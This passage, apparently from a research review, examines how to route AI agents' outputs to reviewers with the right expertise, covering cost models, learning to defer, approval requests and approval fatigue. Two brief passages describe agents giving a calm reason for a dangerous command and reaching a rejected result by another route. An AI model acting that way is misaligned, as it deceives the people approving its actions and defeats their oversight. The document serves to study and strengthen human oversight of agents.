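When several people share a review, each may assume that someone else will do it. Programmers at Meta often sent a change to a whole team without naming a reviewer. In an experiment with about 12,500 programmers, the software named one of the three people it ranked as most suitable. Time in review fell by 11.6 percent, and Rigby and colleagues found no sign that reviewers rushed.

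Group requests can still work well. In *Group versus Individual Review Requests*, Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues (2026) analysed about 66,000 changes to the Firefox browser. Changes sent to a group were less likely to break a working feature, and reviewers accepted them about as quickly as changes sent to individuals. Many of Firefox's groups are responsible for a particular component, and automatic rules send them changes to the relevant files. Whoever takes the review may therefore know the code well, which could explain the better results. But the researchers did not assign the requests at random, so the two sets of changes may have differed in ways they could not measure.

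Naming a reviewer prevents a request from sitting unanswered, but two reviewers may still rely on each other. For example, a second reviewer who sees an approval may read less carefully. The AI Act addresses this for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, by requiring two competent people to confirm a match separately before the organisation acts on it. There are some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

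Adding reviewers is also an inefficient way to make up for missing competence. If the biologist and an equally inexperienced colleague each caught 10 percent of the errors in her scripts, they would catch 19 percent together, provided they noticed errors independently. They would probably catch fewer, because two people who have never heard of a reference group will both overlook the line that names it.

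## Routing peripheral outputs to review in agentic workflows

Adding reviewers helps little if none of them has the missing skill, so the biologist needs a way to get each output to someone, or something, that would notice its errors. An agent can write a script, a chart and a page of results in minutes, and each may need a different check. A routing procedure could work like this:

1. Split the work into outputs that someone can check separately, such as the script, the table of genes, the chart and the written results.
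2. Name the skill needed to find the likely errors in each output. For the script, that is knowing how to compare gene activity between groups, which is narrower than programming.
3. Estimate how well the overseer can find those errors, from past results or a short test if possible.
4. Estimate how often the agent makes errors in this kind of output and what an undetected one would cost.
5. Choose a check by the overseer, a test, an AI reviewer, a specialist, or a combination.
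6. Tell the reviewer what the work is for, where the data came from and which choices the agent made.
7. Record who approved which version and what they checked.
8. Check the assembled work again as a whole.

Researchers have tested some of these steps separately, but the full procedure is only a proposal. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), contains the most detailed framework of this kind, which is also only a proposal. It recommends dividing a task until each piece can be verified, but skipping this process for short, predictable, low-stakes tasks, because organising the review could take more effort than the task is worth.

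### What a specialist's review is worth

In the model from the theory section, a check saves *e* × *d* × *L* on average, where *e* is the chance of an error, *d* the chance that the check catches it, and *L* the loss if it goes uncaught. Suppose 5 percent of the agent's scripts contain an error and an uncaught error costs $10,000. If the biologist catches 20 percent of errors, her review saves an average of $100 per script. A bioinformatician who catches 70 percent saves $350, so the bioinformatician's review is worth using if it costs up to $250 more per script than the biologist's.

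The table adds invented costs and some other options.

| Check | Errors caught | Average saving | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist reads the script | 20% | $100 | $40 | $60 |
| Test with a gene that the drug is known to raise | 40% | $200 | $20 | $180 |
| Bioinformatician | 70% | $350 | $150 | $200 |
| Test, then bioinformatician | 82% | $410 | $170 | $240 |
| AI reviewer, then bioinformatician for flagged scripts | 56% | $280 | $35 | $245 |

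The last row uses the AI reviewer from the earlier example, which flags 80 percent of faulty scripts and 20 percent of sound ones. The bioinformatician reads only the flagged scripts, which are 23 percent of the total. This option has the highest net gain, but the gain depends on the share of faulty scripts the reviewer catches, which the biologist probably doesn't know. If the reviewer tended to miss the same errors as the agent and flagged only 20 percent of faulty scripts, the net gain would fall to $40, less than if the biologist read the script herself. The test followed by the bioinformatician's review has almost as high a net gain and avoids that risk, although it assumes that the two checks miss errors independently.

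Lower stakes can reverse the choice. If the chart were only for a lab meeting and an error would cost $500, the bioinformatician's review would cost $150 but save only $17.50.

The error rate is also uncertain. If a bioinformatician audited 100 past scripts and found five faulty ones, the true rate could plausibly be about 2 to 11 percent. The specialist's advantage over self-review would then range from $100 to $550 per script. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) studies how a firm should divide such checks among many tasks when it doesn't know in advance how reliable the AI is on each. It notes that human judgments also vary, so a firm may need several for each task.

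Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, recommends that people review at least a sample of the work they delegate. But Weiss assumes they have the expertise to judge the quality of that work, so the biologist would need a bioinformatician to audit the sample.

### Why the physician doesn't need another expert

The physician in the theory section recognises 95 percent of the mistakes in the draft replies they inspect, but they inspect only one draft in five, so they catch 19 percent of all mistakes. With the same 5 percent error rate and an average loss of $2,000 per missed mistake, inspecting every draft would save another $76 per reply. Sending every draft to a colleague who inspects them all and recognises 97 percent of the mistakes would save another $78. The extra $2 would not pay for a second physician's time, and a colleague with an equally full inbox might also read only the first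 line.

The physician needs to be able to review drafts without distraction. The clinic could set aside time for messages, send routine ones to a nurse, or display the patient's current medication list beside the draft. Software could also check the medicines in the draft against that list, and this check could have caught the stopped tablet.

More time may not be enough. Physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues missed about two thirds of the planted errors, so 95 percent is probably optimistic. A clinic could plant a few errors itself to test whether protected time helps physicians catch more.

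### Choosing what to review first

A laboratory with one bioinformatician may have more scripts worth reviewing than she can read. An obvious rule is to start with the scripts most likely to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a different score:

risk of error × ease of repair × impact ÷ cost of review.

They tested the score on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half of the answers were deliberately wrong, and there was enough capacity to review 144. Nearly all of the answers selected for review were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by a version of the score with equal review costs. But ranking by risk selected about 43 errors that could be corrected from the available evidence, while the full score selected about 102.

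Despite the improvement, the full score left more of the severe errors unreviewed. In the run that the paper breaks down by type, the score selected none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a claim. Fixed rules also stood in for human reviewers, and an error counted as dealt with only if those rules could correct it. But the biologist would benefit from learning about an error that nobody can repair, because she could leave the result out of her paper. Difficulty of repair should therefore lower a script's priority only if finding the error would change nothing.

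*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) also ranks cases by how much a reviewer's input should improve the decision. Across 25 reader-task pairs, this ranking did better than one that ignored what the reader could contribute, but only where human input could realistically change the decision.

The best order may also depend on how the outputs fit together. Heydari's *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (2026) simulates work with three stages, each with its own specialist, that succeeds only if all three are correct. At first, the AI gets each stage wrong 40 percent of the time, so only 21.6 percent of the unreviewed work succeeds. One rule sends the next review to the stage where the AI is least accurate and breaks ties in favour of the most capable specialist. After review costs were deducted, this rule produced about 11 percent more successful work than choosing stages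 at random.

When the AI didn't learn from the specialists' corrections, even the best adaptive policy had almost no advantage over the best fixed schedule. A laboratory that rents a commercial agent can't count on its corrections improving the agent, so it may do just as well with a fixed schedule.

The MASAI breast screening trial tested varying the amount of review in practice. As Heydari recounts, AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and helped them find cancers. This reduced the reading workload by 44.3 percent compared with two radiologists working without AI, with a similar rate of cancer detection. A follow-up analysis found that AI-supported screening caught a larger share of cancers without more false alarms. But all the reviewers were radiologists, so the trial did not test whether a system can choose the right kind of expert.

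### Learning which expert to ask

Machine learning researchers use the term "learning to defer" for training a system to choose between answering a case, such as a medical image, and passing it to one of several experts. The system learns from past cases that include the right answer and each expert's answer.

*Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) writes out the objective. Let *r*(*x*) = 0 mean that the AI answers case *x*, and *r*(*x*) = *j* mean that expert *j* does. The AI's answer is *h*(*x*), the expert's is *mⱼ*, and the right one is *y*. The system should minimise

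Pr(*r*(*x*) = 0 and *h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) + Σ*ⱼ* Pr(*r*(*x*) = *j* and *mⱼ* ≠ *y*).

The first term is the share of cases that the AI keeps and gets wrong, and the sum adds the share that each expert receives and gets wrong. To minimise the total, the system should find the expert most likely to be right about each case and defer to that expert if they are at least as likely to be right as the AI. If the AI has a 70 percent chance of being right, a statistician 65 percent and a bioinformatician 90 percent, the case should go to the bioinformatician.

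Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *When More Experts Hurt* that, under standard training methods, adding experts can make a system perform worse, even though in theory it could ignore them. The error rate is hard to minimise directly, so these methods use a smoother substitute that rewards the system for favouring the right answer and every expert who gave it. With many experts, the rewards for favouring them overwhelm the signal about the right answer, and the AI becomes worse at the cases it handles itself.

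In one test with photographs and simulated experts on dog breeds, the whole system's error rate rose from 42.7 percent with four experts to 48.0 percent with 20. In each case, Liu and colleagues' remedy rewards only the correct expert that the system already rates highest. With the remedy, the error rate fell slightly, from 42.1 to 41.3 percent. Results with real people's answers were less consistent. On one dataset, going from two experts to eight raised the error rate from 15.2 to 16.7 percent with the standard method and lowered it from 15.2 to 13.4 percent with the remedy. On another, the error rate rose with both methods, but less with the remedy.

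Sending each case to the most suitable reviewer can still overload some of the staff. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) notes that a few experts often receive most of the cases. A laboratory's only bioinformatician could end up with more outputs than she can review carefully.

Some cases need a person. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) tested routing on 1,405 e-commerce labelling decisions. Even a perfect choice between two AI models for each decision would have been right only 79.1 percent of the time, and methods that could send hard cases to people did better. Both models failed on about half of the cases the router sent to people, compared with about 13 percent of the rest.

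These systems need many past cases with known answers, and the answers usually come from a fixed list. A company that has reviewed thousands of similar outputs could build that record, but the biologist's laboratory probably has only a handful of scripts. The expert in these experiments also answers the question from scratch, whereas a reviewer has to find a mistake in work that looks finished.

### Specialists who can only rule things out

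Sometimes no single expert can judge an AI's whole answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from such partial judgments.

For each multiple-choice question, they pick one option at random and ask the specialist in that option whether it is correct. A "yes" reveals the right answer, and a "no" rules out one wrong option. If the AI is right, it never chooses the ruled-out option. If the AI is wrong and there are *K* options, it chooses the ruled-out one with probability 1/(*K* − 1). Its accuracy can therefore be estimated as

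(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2),

where *q* is the share of the AI's answers that avoid the ruled-out option. With four options, an AI that avoids it 90 percent of the time is right about 70 percent of the time. Partial judgments carry less information, so it would take about 386 of them to match the precision of 100 full answers in this example.

Yin and colleagues estimated an AI's accuracy on a set of medical abstracts at 69.7 percent by combining partial and full judgments, and at 70.4 percent from full judgments alone. Estimates from partial judgments alone were unstable with 16 industries and few financial reports. The researchers generated all these judgments from answer keys, so the experiments did not test whether real specialists know the limits of their fields.

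The method could help an organisation estimate *e*, the agent's error rate, but not identify which outputs are wrong. It also requires a list of possible answers, but a script can be wrong in ways nobody has listed. Yin and colleagues suggest using similar judgments in software debugging, where each engineer could confirm that a fault is not in their component. That would narrow the search, but they could all be right and the fault could still be in how the components fit together.

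### Agents that work out what the user knows

Routing by skill also requires estimating what the overseer can judge. Ma and colleagues propose that agents infer this from behaviour. When their participants reviewed work without AI, designers questioned the problem and focused on visuals, product managers asked about the deliverable and its audience, and data scientists and engineers went straight to the method. An agent that recognised such patterns could point out a decision the user had skipped, suggest a question an expert would ask, or deliver the work in smaller pieces with required check-ins.

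Nobody in the experiment used an agent like this, but the results suggest how one might go wrong. If it identified experts by whether they gave critical guidance during review, it would mistake half of the experts for novices. All four participants who gave such guidance were experts, but three of the other four experts reviewed the work only superficially, as did six novices.

If an agent mistakes an expert for a novice, the expert would mostly get some unnecessary explanations. Mistaking a novice for an expert is more dangerous if the agent then omits a check. Even correctly identifying an expert would not justify omitting it, because most of the experts who trained a model still produced the circular flaw. The agent would therefore do better to use inferred expertise to add help than to remove review.

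### How current agents ask for review

Many agents already stop and ask people for approval. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking when the agent's estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set limit. This rule determines when the agent asks but not whom it asks. It could also miss silent errors, because an agent that hasn't noticed a wrong baseline, for example, may estimate a high chance of success.

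The request usually goes to the person using the agent. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the main alternative to asking the user was often an AI reviewer that the user had little or no control over. *From Intent to Execution* (2026) describes a more flexible design that gives people their own roles in the workflow and lets the system consult them when it is uncertain. One of them could be a bioinformatician, but the design doesn't guarantee that the person consulted has the right skill.

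Products also differ in what they ask people to approve. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests show a command on a single line, while some agents, such as the coding agent Devin, ask for approval of a whole plan. The biologist could judge a plan that included the step "use the vehicle samples as the baseline", but she would learn nothing useful from the command that runs the script.

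The wording of a request can mislead people too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that runs agents, warns that an agent may give a calm reason for a dangerous command. It recommends displaying the software's own warning first and never treating silence as approval. Four of the five systems it tested wait indefinitely for an answer. This prevents accidental approval, but the person who answers may still be unable to judge the request.

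### Wrong labels and overconfident users

An agent could label a biologist's R script "R programming" and send it to a software engineer, who finds the code tidy and approves it. Tomašev and colleagues argue that narrow tasks are easier than general ones to match to the right skill. But if R chose the baseline by default, the agent may not list that choice as a task.

For familiar kinds of work, specialists should write the labels instead. A bioinformatician could decide once that every script using DESeq2 needs a reviewer who can confirm the baseline and the correction for processing dates. For new kinds of work, a specialist could check a sample of the agent's labels. Reviewers also need an easy way to answer "not my field", and the organisation should not count that answer as a review.

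Users can also misjudge how closely they supervise AI. In Ma and colleagues' study, novices were often less involved than their own descriptions of how they work with AI suggested. Doing an unfamiliar task evidently did little to correct this. Only four of the 20 participants changed their descriptions after the session, and three of those four claimed more involvement than before.

A short test would be more informative than another questionnaire. The laboratory could give the biologist ten old scripts, five of them with known errors, and count how many of those five she identifies. The test would be too small to distinguish a reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors from one who catches 80 percent, but it would probably show if she catches very few. Until she takes it, she could follow Greenwood and Freeman's rule for journals and send her scripts to a specialist by default.

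### What the reviewer needs to see

A specialist can miss an error if the review request leaves out the information needed to spot it. For example, if the sample processing dates are only in the biologist's notebook, a bioinformatician who receives only the script can't tell that it should correct for them. The request should include the scientific question, a description of the samples, the agent's choices and the specific points to check.

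*From Review to Reuse* (2026) tested one way to provide context by having some participants review an agent's work through a chat record and others through a workflow that displayed each step with its inputs and outputs. The workflow group recalled more of the agent's major steps. The workflow's benefit was clearer when the error was visible in the structure of the steps than when the agent had mistaken a fictional place on a CV for a real location in Europe. A reversed baseline could be just as hard to spot if the workflow shows only a step called "compare groups".

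The agent should also list its assumptions and anything it could not establish. *A-SAW* (2026), a workflow for writing software architecture documents, requires agents to mark such gaps. If the agent noted that nobody had supplied the processing dates, the bioinformatician would have a reason to ask for them.

Specialists also have too little time to examine everything. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) divides the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as the strength of the evidence and the experimental design, and directs human attention to those where the AI is least certain. This could save time, but it would miss errors in the aspects where the AI is confident. A specialist's standing list of common silent errors would help catch these.

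### Errors between approved parts

The finished work can be wrong even if every reviewer does a good job. For example, the biologist might approve a paragraph that the agent wrote from the reversed results, and a bioinformatician might then correct and approve the script. The new chart would show a gene rising while the paragraph said that it fell. In their study of AI-written papers, Lee, Kim and colleagues found that such mismatches are common in agents' work.

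Splitting work into smaller parts makes it easier to find a reviewer for each one but creates more places where the parts can conflict. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a similar problem when agents delegate to other agents in a chain, where a small misunderstanding can spread if each agent carries out its instructions without questioning them. Small risks also add up across parts. If each of five parts has a 2 percent chance of containing an error after review, and the errors are independent, almost 10 percent of the finished pieces will contain at least one.

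The best protection against mismatches is to tie each approval to a version of the output and cancel it when anything the output depends on changes. Correcting the script would then send the chart and the paragraph back for review. Before publication, someone should also rerun the whole analysis from the original data.

One person should then follow a few results from beginning to end. The biologist could take a gene whose expression she knows the drug raises and look for it in the original counts, the table, the chart and the text. She can do this without reading code. This check would reveal the contradiction, but it doesn't replace the bioinformatician's review.

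A good record makes these checks easier. A-SAW lists the agent as a document's author until a human expert has reviewed it. The reviewer's signature then transfers responsibility. The revision history lists each change and who requested it, and people in two roles must approve the final version. Such a record shows who is responsible for each part, but someone must also be responsible for how the parts fit together.

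### When approval becomes a habit

Routing can also fail because it produces too many approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the request gave them too little information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

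Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that agents not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect fatigue. They also recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the entire approach. Otherwise, if a biologist rejects an agent's command, the agent might reach the same bad result another way.

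Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked fewer inappropriate actions than either case-by-case approval or an AI reviewer. People had explicitly approved most of the inappropriate actions that went ahead.

For routine safety decisions, an automated check may work better than human review. In Anthropic's test with paid testers, its automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while people stopped 13.6 percent. Anthropic sells the product it was testing, but the difference is very large. The check returns control to the user if it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. But it is meant to catch actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own systems, so a script with the wrong baseline would not meet its criteria. It helps with peripheral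 work mainly by leaving people more attention for such outputs.

An organisation can test whether the remaining approvals involve real review. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also recommends planting harmless but wrong proposals, with a safeguard that prevents them from taking effect. A laboratory could occasionally add a script with a reversed baseline to the bioinformatician's queue. If she approves it despite knowing how to find the error, the scripts are reaching someone with the right expertise but she isn't checking them carefully enough, and the laboratory should send her fewer.
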